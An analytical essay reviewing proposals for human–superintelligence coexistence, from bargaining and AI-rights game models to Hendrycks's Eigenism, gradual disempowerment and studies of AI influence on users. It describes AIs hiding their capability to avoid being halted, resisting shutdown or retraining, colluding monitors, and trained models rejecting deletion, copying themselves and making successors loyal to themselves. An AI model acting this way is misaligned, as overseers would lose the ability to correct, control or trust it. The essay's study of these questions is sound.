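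The condition does not include the AI's capability, so even an enormously capable machine could have reason to keep people if it still needed them for a large part of its output. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI systems depend on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable they are.

Even if people can bargain with a superintelligence, they may get poor terms. Bargaining guarantees each party only what it would have without a deal, and for people that could be less than they had before AI. If an AI can buy the same input from any of several groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than that minimum. Only those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips, keep their bargaining power, and they may not share what they gain.

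Mitochondria and domestic animals suggest that very unequal partnerships can last. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last as long as the stronger partner needs the weaker or controls its reproduction. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do what the mitochondrion did. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them.

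### Knowing when to stop, and what it would cost

A partnership that still benefits both sides can fail if the stronger party underrates what it gets from the weaker. A superintelligence should seldom make that mistake. But it would also recognise when people no longer contributed enough to justify supporting them, and it would probably recognise this before they did.

People might not learn how capable a superintelligence had become. In Mohseni's model, people halt any AI they recognise as highly capable. If such AIs are not too common, and hiding their ability has little downside and is hard to detect, they all hide it, including the well-intentioned ones, because they too expect to be halted. People then learn nothing about capability from tests, and catching an AI hiding its ability doesn't show that it has bad intentions.

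An AI's growing power also makes its promises hard to believe. It may offer generous terms today but be able to ignore them later. People who expect this may stop its development while they can, even if both sides would have done better had development continued and the AI kept its promise. A reliable promise would have to bind an AI that might eventually outwit whoever enforces it. Mohseni concludes that people should negotiate binding commitments early, while they can still refuse.

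People could also deter a superintelligence from breaking the partnership by threatening to damage it. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (Yamakawa, 2024) suggests, among other measures, a switch for attacking a superintelligence with electromagnetic pulses worldwide, and bluffing about kill switches that do not exist. Yamakawa warns that such measures could destroy trust between the two sides. A fixed threat would also become less effective over time, because the damage would shrink relative to what the AI can produce. And if only the threat holds the AI back, the relationship is no longer mutualistic, because the AI would do better without people.

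### Giving machines something to lose

Law might make peace more valuable to an AI than conflict. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) starts from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and it has the legal right to do so. The system has an equally good reason to resist, since it cannot pursue its goals once it is switched off. Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a game in which each side either attacks, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignores the other and pursues its own aims. In each cell below, the first number is the human payoff and the second is the AI's.

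| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI leaves them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. People do better by attacking in either case, and the same holds for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

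Threatening the AI with punishment would change little, because it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be shut down would also change little, because people could not credibly promise to honour it as AI grew stronger, and it helps one side roughly as much as it hurts the other. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs be allowed to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment, and courts could enforce an agreement of that size. Billions of such exchanges would create wealth that either side would lose by attacking.

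With the payoffs above, trade would have to raise the value of peace from 3,000 to more than 5,000 before a side did best by showing restraint when the other did. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do best to attack, so each would also need reason to trust the other.

The proposal to give AI legal rights depends on people having something to trade. Salib and Goldstein limit it to moderately powerful AI, which could do great harm but would run a risk in all-out conflict. They accept that much stronger systems "may simply not need anything from humans", but add that a superintelligence would not necessarily be such a system, because comparative advantage may keep people valuable to it for a long time. Mohseni objects that rights support trade only while trading is worth more to the AI than defecting, and that the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops depending on people. If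 both are right, legal rights could keep the peace between people and AI during a dangerous transition without securing it afterwards.

### Mutual benefit under supervision

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, Somyajit Chakraborty proposes conditional mutualism, in which institutions keep the exchange between people and AI reciprocal and reversible. The proposal scores a society by

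*J* = *αS* + *βU* + *γR* + *δD* − *λC*,

where *S* is safety, *U* mutual usefulness, *R* reversibility, *D* the AI's freedom to develop and *C* conflict. The Greek letters are weights. In the model, society always moves in the direction that raises *J* fastest. Chakraborty proves that it will settle into one stable state from any starting point if the forces that restrain growth and conflict, including governance, outweigh the strongest reinforcement from mutual benefit. Mutual benefit needs restraining because each side's growth feeds the other's.

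Chakraborty then simulated a simpler version with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI and 7.0 per cent to a state in which neither side gained much. The outcome depended mostly on the AI's initial level of development, with high levels leading to domination. In a separate comparison, an index of coexistence was 0.991 with moderate governance and 0.320 with none. Too much governance prevented domination but stifled the AI's development, and the index was 0.352.

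The percentages describe a grid of starting points and are not probabilities, since Chakraborty did not estimate the parameters from any real society. The outcome depended on the starting point, so the condition for a single stable state cannot have held in the simulation. A larger problem is that the model assumes society climbs towards higher values of *J*. A superintelligence would be part of that society, but the model gives it no goals of its own that could pull society in another direction. The model describes what governance might do for parties already disposed to coexist, but cannot show that a superintelligence would be one of them.

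### Partners who are not useful

Some researchers have tried to plan for a superintelligence that gains little or nothing from people. Yamakawa assumes that people will be unable to control it as they wish, and proposes a field of research on surviving alongside it. Researchers would study its motives, look for ways to influence it and help people adapt. They would also ask how valuable people are to it, as labour or as a source of culture from which it might build an ethics, and at what stage it would stop needing them. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024), a version of the proposal, also includes the well-being of AI among the field's aims.

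The best outcome would be a superintelligence that valued all sentient beings whether or not they were useful to it. Yamakawa (2024), in *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, acknowledges that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason to doubt this would happen. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so altruism need not come with intelligence.

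In June 2025 Yamakawa published a manifesto for symbiosis between humans and AIs, and the following month he described four ways to support it at the Tokyo meeting covered in *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*. The first is research into how AIs might form an ethics favourable to people through their own interactions. The second is an "AI immune system", in which AIs police other AIs that go wrong. The third is a mutual benefit treaty, an international framework for people and AIs to defend one another. The fourth is human organisations that AIs trust, which would help to lead a transition from human to joint to AI-led government. This handover would at least be deliberate, unlike gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anyone planning it. *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision* describes one such organisation, a permanent point of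 contact that AIs would trust more than any other human body. The plans are at an early stage, and when the AI Alignment Network (2026) announced a chapter for this work, chaired by Yamakawa, the chapter had not yet drawn up a mission.

Someone at the Tokyo meeting asked what people could offer AIs, and Yamakawa answered that AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy that biological societies have developed. These lessons are valuable, but a superintelligence could learn them once and retain them, so they give people little to bargain with later.

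Mohseni's model shows a weakness in the immune system. Suppose AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, and well-behaved ones leave a tenth of theirs to people. AIs that leave nothing will spread unless penalties take at least a tenth of their resources on average. If honest monitors catch half of these offenders and confiscate 40 per cent of what they hold, the average loss is a fifth, which is enough to stop them spreading. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, detection falls as offenders multiply among them, and with these numbers the offenders take over once they make up more than half of the population. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

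In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues propose building concern for people into an AI early, while people can still correct it. They combine outside oversight with a capacity for empathy in the AI itself. For the oversight, people make the final decisions and automated tools look for misaligned values. For the empathy, the AI would first develop a sense of self, including an awareness of the effects of its actions. It would then learn to infer what others think and feel, and come to treat their interests as its own. They base this approach on mammalian morality, which they say grew out of care for offspring and spread to mates, kin and groups.

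Zeng and colleagues recognise that an AI that understands other minds can also deceive them better, which is one reason they keep the oversight. A harder problem is that machines have no evolutionary history of raising young. In mammals, understanding others and caring about them developed together, but engineers might build a machine that understands others without caring about them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has proposed a more radical basis for care, in which a machine would count people as part of itself.

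Zeng and colleagues also expect human values to change. They see no good reason for a superintelligence to keep to conventional human values, and think people and machines should work out shared ones together. For example, people would have to respect an AI's privacy, and AIs would have to practise altruism. Yet they also want the superintelligence to remain fundamentally centred on humans. It is unclear how it could stay that way while values were decided jointly, if the two sides disagreed and one could always out-argue the other. Zeng and colleagues admit that nothing guarantees harmony, and that if either side fails, the whole effort fails.

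### Does symbiosis assume what it needs to secure?

Critics of these proposals object that people could live as equals with a superintelligence only if its makers had already aligned or controlled it, because otherwise it would eventually do something catastrophic. If its makers had aligned it, the critics argue, the alignment would be protecting people, and the idea of symbiosis would add nothing.

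Supporters of Yamakawa's manifesto reply that they want more work on alignment. Its announcement described humans and AIs pursuing well-being on equal terms, but supporters say that coexistence need not be equal, and they accept that people would have little to offer an all-powerful machine. They are concerned with worlds in which control fails and the superintelligence is neither fully aligned nor wholly indifferent. They argue that working out beforehand how people might keep some of what they value would help in such a world.

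The reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on whether partial concern would be enough to protect people. Mohseni gives the minimum concern required of an AI that no longer needs people. Let *a* be the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare relative to its own goal. For people to be better off than before AI, *a* must be at least *kx* / (*kx* + *b*), where *k* is what the AI can achieve with all resources, *x* is again the share people need and *b* is their welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. If people need 5 per cent of resources, the minimum weight is 0.44 when *k* is 10 and 0.99 when *k* is 1,000. These numbers depend on the units, but in any units, the more an AI could do with the resources people use, the more it has to care about people to leave them alone.

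This assumes the AI always has a use for more resources. If its goals can be satisfied, or if technology reduces the resources people need as fast as it increases what the AI could do with them, the required weight levels off below 1, and an imperfectly aligned superintelligence might leave people enough. Mohseni doubts that human needs can shrink indefinitely, because people will always require some land, food and energy. People's prospects under a partly aligned superintelligence therefore depend less on their usefulness to it than on whether its demand for resources has a limit.

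## Making people part of what a machine counts as itself

A superintelligence that no longer needed people would leave them the resources they live on only if it cared about them a great deal. Engineers could try to control it with rules and restraints, but Hendrycks argues in *Eigenism* (2026) that restraints work only while the people imposing them can outwit the machine. He proposes changing what the machine regards as itself. Parents reorganise their lives around an infant who could never force them to, and Hendrycks thinks they do this because the child is part of their extended self. An AI that regarded particular people this way would have the same reason to protect them as to protect itself.

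His theory takes its name from the German *eigen*, meaning "own", and starts with the puzzle of what an AI should count as itself when people can copy, pause, split and merge it. An AI that identified only with its running process would regard a move to a new server as death and every copy of itself as a rival. One that identified with its memories and character would accept the move but resist an update that erased them.

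### Connected wellbeing

An agent of the kind Hendrycks describes values an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how much of the agent each of them carries:

*S*<sub>*u*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *c*<sub>*u*</sub>(*i*) × *w*(*i*).

Here *u* is the agent's identity pattern, meaning the memories, relationships, values and traits that make it who it is. The sum covers every being *i* that has wellbeing, and *w*(*i*) is how well that being is doing. The being's connectedness, *c*<sub>*u*</sub>(*i*), measures from 0 to 1 how much of the pattern it carries. An egoist gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between, because he accepts the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival comes in degrees.

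To measure connectedness, he divides the pattern into pieces of information and shares the credit for each piece among those who carry it. He uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. If the pieces are independent of one another, the rule reduces to

*c*<sub>*u*</sub>(*i*) = (1 / *H*(*u*)) × Σ<sub>*X*</sub> *H*(*X*) / *n*(*X*),

where *H*(*u*) is the total information in the pattern, *H*(*X*) is the information in piece *X*, and *n*(*X*) is the number of active entities that carry it. The sum covers the pieces that *i* carries. A memory that only two people have therefore counts half for each, and a fact that everyone knows counts for almost nothing in anyone.

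Suppose a person's pattern has 100 units of information. She alone holds 40 of them and shares the other 60 with a million people, so her connectedness is about 0.40. Someone then makes an imperfect copy of her, with 30 of the private units and all the shared ones. She keeps full credit for the 10 private units the copy lacks and splits the credit for the other 30 with it equally, which gives her 0.25 and the copy 0.15. If she dies, the copy becomes the only holder of those 30 units, and its connectedness rises to 0.30.

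| | Original | Copy | The million others together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 0.40 | – | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| After copying | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| After the original dies | – | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If she and the copy were equally well off, her death would remove only the ten units that nobody else had. Hendrycks accepts this kind of result. He compares deleting identical copies of an AI to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which leaves the play intact. Deletion becomes more serious as the copies' experiences diverge, because each then holds something the others lack.

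Hendrycks accounts for the future by adding up connected wellbeing over time as well as across beings. Because information degrades as it passes from one carrier to another, connectedness tends to fall over time, so the near future counts for more than the distant future without a separate discount rate. An agent also has a reason to pass on its pattern, since whatever carries it now will eventually fail.

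### Identity engineering

Hendrycks calls his approach to AI safety "identity engineering". An AI and one person would spend years working on problems together and having conversations nobody else knew about. Much of the AI's pattern would then be in that person. He therefore regards personalisation and privacy as safety measures. A model that serves hundreds of millions of people in much the same way is not closely connected to any of them. If its developer fed each private history back into the shared model, those histories would no longer be unique.

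Many such pairs are supposed to protect humanity as a whole, because an attack on people in general would be an attack on part of many AIs, which would unite to stop it. An AI that abandoned a weaker partner would also give other AIs a reason to distrust it, since any of them might be the weaker partner one day. This second argument assumes that AIs would see people and other AIs as partners of the same kind. They might not, just as people do business with farmers who slaughter old cows without fearing the same treatment.

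There is some evidence that what a model takes itself to be affects its choices. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its running process or its goal. The statements expressed no preferences. Models that learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights, and those that identified with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject ending it. When an identical deployment would carry on, however, models that identified with something copyable accepted their own shutdown in 74 to 95 per cent of responses, compared with 47 per cent before training.

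Both results fit Hendrycks's theory, although they come from stated choices in hypothetical scenarios, and none of the identities included a person. Other results are less favourable to it. The models that identified with something copyable also approved making extra copies of themselves about three times as often as before. When Hao and Ho let models configure a more capable successor, those that identified with their goal, their preferences or their model family made the successor a continuation of themselves in over 40 per cent of responses. The untrained models did so in 4 per cent and nearly always had the successor follow the operator. Giving an AI a richer sense of self may lead it to defend and spread itself more, as well as to protect the people it identifies with.

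### The continuation commons

Bonds between individuals end when one of them dies, so Hendrycks adds an arrangement between generations, which he calls the continuation commons. A community of people and AIs would pool resources to preserve its members. The resources would first go to medicine for people and computing power for AIs. Later they might go to reconstructing the dead from archives of their writings, relationships and biology, or from an AI's saved weights. Every generation of minds is powerful for a while and then obsolete, so each would have a reason to uphold the norm of looking after its predecessors, because it will later need the same care.

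A future community could not restore everyone at once, so it would have to choose whom to restore. Minds that had destroyed archives or gambled with civilisation would get less computing power, or none. Hendrycks points out that this penalty would save resources, and that anyone with the power to restore minds could impose it alone. He adds that an agent cannot rule out already being in a simulation that will determine how much of a future it gets.

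The arrangement gives an AI a reason to behave well only if it expects to become weak and then depend on others. That may be true of an AI that competitors will overtake in a year. A superintelligence that could maintain itself, or design its successor to be loyal to it, would lose much less if it forfeited its place in the arrangement.

### Crowds of generic minds

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an essay for a general audience, Hendrycks argues against total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of wellbeing and could therefore favour replacing people with happier or more numerous AIs. He offers his own theory, Eigenism, as an alternative that "does not recommend replacing humans".

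The argument treats a community as having a pattern of its own, made up of its laws, history, relationships and shared memories. Suppose *N* people with wellbeing *w*<sub>old</sub> carry this pattern, and *M* newcomers arrive with wellbeing *w*<sub>new</sub>. The newcomers share only generic information with the community, such as its language, and *g* is the fraction of the pattern that this makes up. The credit for it was already there, so the newcomers can only take it from the existing members. The total changes by about

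(*M* / (*N* + *M*)) × *g* × (*w*<sub>new</sub> − *w*<sub>old</sub>).

In Hendrycks's example, a billion people live joyful lives and someone proposes adding a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If the people's wellbeing is 10, the AIs' is 1 and *g* is 0.2, adding the AIs lowers the total from 10 to 8.2. The AIs can contribute no more than 0.2 however many there are, whereas a utilitarian sum would rise without limit as more were added.

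The argument works because the newcomers are barely happy. If the AIs had a wellbeing of 1,000, the total would rise to 208. If the people then died out, it would fall only to 200, still twenty times what it was before the AIs existed, and the AIs could make up the difference by using the people's resources to become 4 per cent happier. With these numbers, generic minds more than five times as happy as people could replace them and raise the total. Hendrycks considers an AI whose bliss is thousands of times more intense than any human's, and replies that it would have no connection to the community. But an AI trained on human writing would carry people's language and much of their common culture. At a thousand times human wellbeing, it would need to carry only a thousandth of the pattern to add as much to the total as a person does.

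Dividing a fixed amount of credit has other odd results. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* that adding miserable people to a world where everyone is even more miserable would count as an improvement, because the newcomers would take credit from people who are worse off. Adding happy people to a world where everyone is slightly happier would count as a loss.

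### What an AI loses when its human dies

Identity engineering depends on the AI losing part of itself when its human dies. Hendrycks does not test this with numbers, but the calculation below does, using his simplified formula and the kind of pair he recommends.

Suppose an AI carries the whole of its own pattern, its human carries 40 per cent of it, and nobody else carries any. The AI gets full credit for the 60 per cent it holds alone and half the credit for the rest, so its connectedness is 0.80 and the human's is 0.20. With *w*<sub>A</sub> for the AI's wellbeing and *w*<sub>H</sub> for the human's, the total is 0.8*w*<sub>A</sub> + 0.2*w*<sub>H</sub>. If the human dies, the AI gets all the credit and the total becomes *w*<sub>A</sub>. The change is

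0.2 × (*w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>H</sub>).

The AI loses from the human's death only if the human was better off than the AI. If they were equally well off, the death makes no difference, and if the AI was better off, it gains. A closer bond does not solve this, because raising the human's share of the pattern to 80 per cent would double the AI's gain as well as its possible loss. The AI might grieve, which would lower *w*<sub>A</sub> and give it a reason to keep the human alive. But Hendrycks himself rejects this kind of reason when he criticises egoists for valuing a child only through the parent's feelings.

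The result changes if the human alone holds part of the pattern. Suppose the AI alone holds 60 per cent, the human alone holds 10 per cent, and both hold the remaining 30. The human's connectedness is then 0.25, and her death changes the total by 0.15*w*<sub>A</sub> − 0.25*w*<sub>H</sub>. If the two were equally well off, the AI loses a tenth of the total, but it gains if it was more than two-thirds better off than she was.

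Counting the future does not change the result by itself, since the same difference accumulates for longer, but it matters if the AI might fail before the human dies. Suppose the AI in the earlier 40 per cent example has a one-in-ten chance of failing, which would leave the human as the only carrier of the part they share. Averaged over both possibilities, an AI as well off as its human would lose by her death, but one more than about 22 per cent better off would still gain. A backup in another data centre would also be better insurance for the AI than a person, because it could restore the whole pattern and would not grow old.

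Hendrycks's appendices come close to this result but contain no reply to it. One measures the harm of a death by comparing future connected wellbeing with and without that death, which is the comparison made above. Another derives the formula for generic newcomers, in which credit moves between carriers according to the same difference in wellbeing.

An optional refinement comes closest to an answer. It gives extra protection to carriers nobody could reconstruct in time, such as a spouse or the last speaker of a language. For the most irreplaceable carriers, the agent counts the logarithm of wellbeing. This falls towards minus infinity as wellbeing approaches zero, so no gain elsewhere could justify destroying one of them. But if an AI already held everything it shared with its human, it would have nothing to reconstruct, so the human would not qualify. The prohibition also disappears when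 Hendrycks extends the function to cover suffering, because he replaces ln(*w*) with ln(*w* + 1), which is zero when wellbeing is zero. He thinks the refinement is probably unnecessary, since a far-sighted agent would guard any carrier that had no backup, but such an agent could also make a backup.

The problem comes from dividing the credit among carriers, which the theory doesn't require. If every carrier got full credit for what it carried, the AI would always lose 0.4*w*<sub>H</sub> when its human died. But the argument against crowds relies on dividing the credit, and it would fail if each of a hundred trillion generic minds got full credit too.

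A different rule might avoid this. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), William MacAskill sets out a theory in which the first few lives of a given kind count almost in full, and further near-duplicates add less and less, up to a limit. If Hendrycks adopted this rule, a history that two parties shared could count nearly fully in both, but many more parties sharing it would add little. The limit applies to total wellbeing as well as to numbers, so it would also cap what extremely happy minds could contribute. Hendrycks would have to give up his requirement that no part of a pattern count twice. He would also face a difficulty that MacAskill acknowledges, that the value of creating a life can depend on how many similar lives exist far away or existed long ago. The rule would not by itself favour people, because MacAskill's theory is impartial and a sufficiently varied population of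 other minds could do as well as humanity or better.

Under Hendrycks's present rule, even a human who carried everything the AI carried would have a connectedness, and so a weight, of only 0.5. That is well below the weight close to 1 that a very capable AI may need to give people in Mohseni's model.

### Strangers, the unpartnered and the archived

This theory gives the least weight to traits that all humans share. Each of the eight billion people with the capacity for friendship, or the fear of death, gets almost no weight for that trait. If half of them died, their share would pass to the survivors, and the total would change only by what had been distinctive about the dead and by any difference in wellbeing. Bentham's Bulldog draws the extreme conclusion that killing ten billion happy people without replacing them could be neutral, if they had copies or if their share of concern passed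 to others who were better off.

In Hendrycks's estimates, concern falls steeply from the self to strangers. For a representative person, connectedness is 0.577 for the self, 0.093 for a spouse, 0.070 for a close AI companion and 6.3 × 10<sup>−13</sup> for a foreign stranger. A person therefore counts over 900 billion times as much to themselves as a foreign stranger does, and the family dog counts for more than three-quarters as much as all 7.8 billion foreign strangers together. He calls the estimates illustrative, and adds that people have further reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone gains from a society that condemns cruelty. The estimates also cover how much of a person an AI companion would carry, but people's safety depends on how much of an AI its human would carry, which he does not estimate.

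People with no AI partner would be strangers to every AI. An AI might protect them because its own human loved them, or because harming them would damage its reputation, but those reasons are weakest for people who are isolated or poor, or who refuse to have an AI. Like a parent with unlimited power and almost no concern for other people's children, an AI with a partner could take resources from millions of strangers to make its own human slightly more comfortable. The alliance meant to defend humanity would have no direct stake in stopping an attack that spared everyone with a partner.

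An archive might also serve the AI's purposes as well as a living person would. Hendrycks replies that a living person is the "highest-fidelity archive" of their own pattern, and says he does not want simulations to replace embodied lives. But the advantage in fidelity would shrink as scanning and recording improved. A better reply is that a living person, unlike a file, can keep having new experiences with the AI. The formula leaves this out because it measures connectedness against the AI's current pattern, which does not include experiences that have not happened yet.

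Hendrycks urges people to preserve their writings, relationship histories and biological records so that future minds can restore them. But the calculation above suggests that an AI has most reason to keep a person alive while she holds something that exists nowhere else, and that each record she archives weakens that reason.

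## How a partnership can become absorption without anyone deciding it

Hendrycks's proposal, like most of the others so far, concerns what a superintelligence would want. People could also be displaced by machines that wish them no harm, if they hand over one task after another to whatever does it best. They would keep their bodies, property and votes, but machines would draft the contracts they signed, supply the arguments that convinced them and run the offices they nominally headed.

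A partnership with AI becomes absorption when people's choices, beliefs and institutions come mainly from machines and people can no longer change that by wanting to. This doesn't require a brain implant or a union like the one in which mitochondria lost their independence. Nobody has to choose the outcome, because each step toward it can make sense for the person who takes it.

### Why institutions serve people

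*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) named this process and starts from the idea that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. Employers pay wages because the work would not get done otherwise, and firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. A government relies on citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it cannot ignore them altogether. Cultures also depend on people, because a way of life that starved its followers would soon have nobody to carry it on.

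AI could remove the need for people in the economy, the state and culture one by one. Once machines do the work, firms can prosper by selling to other firms' machines. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". When machines produce most of the culture, ideas that are bad for people can keep spreading even if the people who believe them die out.

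The losses reinforce one another because people usually use one institution to repair another. If wages collapse, they can vote for redistribution. If the government ignores them, they can strike, and if that fails, they can persuade one another to demand something better. But a strike gives workers no leverage when nobody needs their labour, and persuasion becomes harder when machines write most of what people read, some of it on the government's behalf.

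Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its designers intended. David Duvenaud, a co-author, took the same view in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. The paper describes the loss as global and permanent. It could end in extinction, because people need many resources to flourish, and institutions that did not need people would have other uses for those resources. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this.

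### Who would let it happen?

Losing wages need not mean losing all income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that if AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the capital, and by default the owners are human. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. It accepts that a small group of owners might become extremely powerful, but some humans would still be in charge, though that is little comfort to everyone else. It estimates that the disempowerment of all humans, with AI properly aligned, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

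It is also hard to see how the owners themselves would lose control. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Honest AIs would warn them where events were heading, and a group that small can reach an agreement. Owners could keep up with faster competitors by delegating every decision to an AI that still served their interests and told them truthfully how things were going. Competition therefore wouldn't force them to give up control, even if a firm that waited days for its directors to decide would lose to one whose AI decided in seconds. The notes add that leaving decisions to such an AI might be a great improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

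Much therefore depends on whether people would insist on honest AI, and the same notes describe how they might not. Suppose about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers, along with hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. Customers come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who gain an advantage by handing control to AI adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that an AI's pursuit of its own pointless aims is nobody else's business. Truthful AI remains on sale, but most people take warnings from its users as attacks on their own status. Humanity's share of resources shrinks even though no AI in this story seeks power.

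In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that optimists tend to move the hard part of the problem to whichever part of society nobody is examining. The objection about ownership is open to this complaint, because people's influence over culture would depend on their wealth, their wealth on property law, and property law on a state that no longer needed most of them.

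Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. The paper's term "social singularity" means a rupture that the expectation of superintelligence alone could cause before it arrived. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines two decades later. The people whom AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those workers were. In the European Union, though, a tradition of protecting workers might soften shocks that would cause turmoil elsewhere.

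Resistance is likely, but it works best while people are still needed. Hollywood's screenwriters could demand rules on AI in 2023 because the studios could not make films without writers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a gradual problem leaves time to respond as it becomes clearer. Time does help people understand the problem, but they may be losing the power to act on it over the same period.

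### What AI does to its users now

In October 2026, *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported several experts' warnings that people might become "empty vessels" for an AI's decisions. The article draws on interviews by CBS News and on Kulveit's paper, and mentions signs of "cognitive surrender", in which people, especially students, let an AI's answer replace their own thinking. Researchers who have measured AI's effects on users have found narrower changes than the headline suggests.

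The largest of these studies, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Two of its four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used language models to grade each conversation, from none to severe, for three risks: that the AI would distort the user's picture of reality, make value judgements on the user's behalf, or take over actions that should express the user's values.

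Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

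In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average, as did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many had noticed and said so. This fits the story in which customers choose flattering AI, since people seem to penalise the harms they can see. Risky conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a change in the models, in the users, or in how much users were willing to confide.

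The rates are approximate. The automated grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The study also assessed each conversation in isolation. If severe distortions were spread evenly across users, someone who had ten conversations a day would encounter about three a year. They probably cluster among certain people, who would encounter many more.

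Experiments can show more directly that AI changes what people think. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant configured to favour one answer. People with the assistant argued for its favoured answer more often than people who wrote without help, and their own opinions had shifted the same way in a survey afterwards.

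AI can also make people's work more alike. Padmakumar and He (2024) compared essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, or with a model trained further on human feedback. Only the model trained on feedback made people's essays more similar. The similarity came from the text the model contributed, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied. In a study of 36 people by Anderson and colleagues (2024), different users' ideas were more alike when they brainstormed with ChatGPT than with another creativity aid, and they felt less responsible for the ideas ChatGPT helped them produce.

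The best-known evidence on how using AI affects skill comes from four Polish centres where doctors had begun using it to spot growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Because the study was observational, a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the fall.

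Together these results show that AI can shift opinions within one sitting and may weaken a skill within months, but not that the changes last. Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions right after the writing task, and Budzyń and colleagues did not test whether the doctors' skill came back with practice. To learn about a lasting partnership, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, randomly assign some to use less AI, and see what recovered when they stopped using it. Even then, researchers would learn little about people who had relied on AI since childhood, or about machines that were better than their users at everything.

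Studies of individuals also cannot show whether Kulveit and colleagues are right about institutions, because an employee could get excellent advice from her AI every day, and think more clearly as a result, while her employer and her government gradually stopped needing her.

### Depending on a machine and being steered by one

A doctor who finds fewer growths without AI than she used to has become more dependent on it, but her aim is still to find them. Dependence means being unable to do something without help. Authorship means that a person's aims and judgements are their own, so that the person can examine the reasons for them and would revise them if those reasons failed. Either dependence or a loss of authorship can occur without the other.

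Someone may be helpless without glasses, but this is only dependence, because the glasses don't influence where the wearer chooses to look. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about satellite navigation, which led people to lose the ability to steer by the stars but left them no less able to go where they wanted.

Writing changes its users more deeply. People who can write things down need to memorise less and can follow arguments too long to hold in their heads. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position: AI as Part of Self*, note that supports like writing and numeracy have often reorganised mental work without causing a decline. Generative AI differs because it also weighs the evidence and recommends what to do, tasks that people still do themselves when they write.

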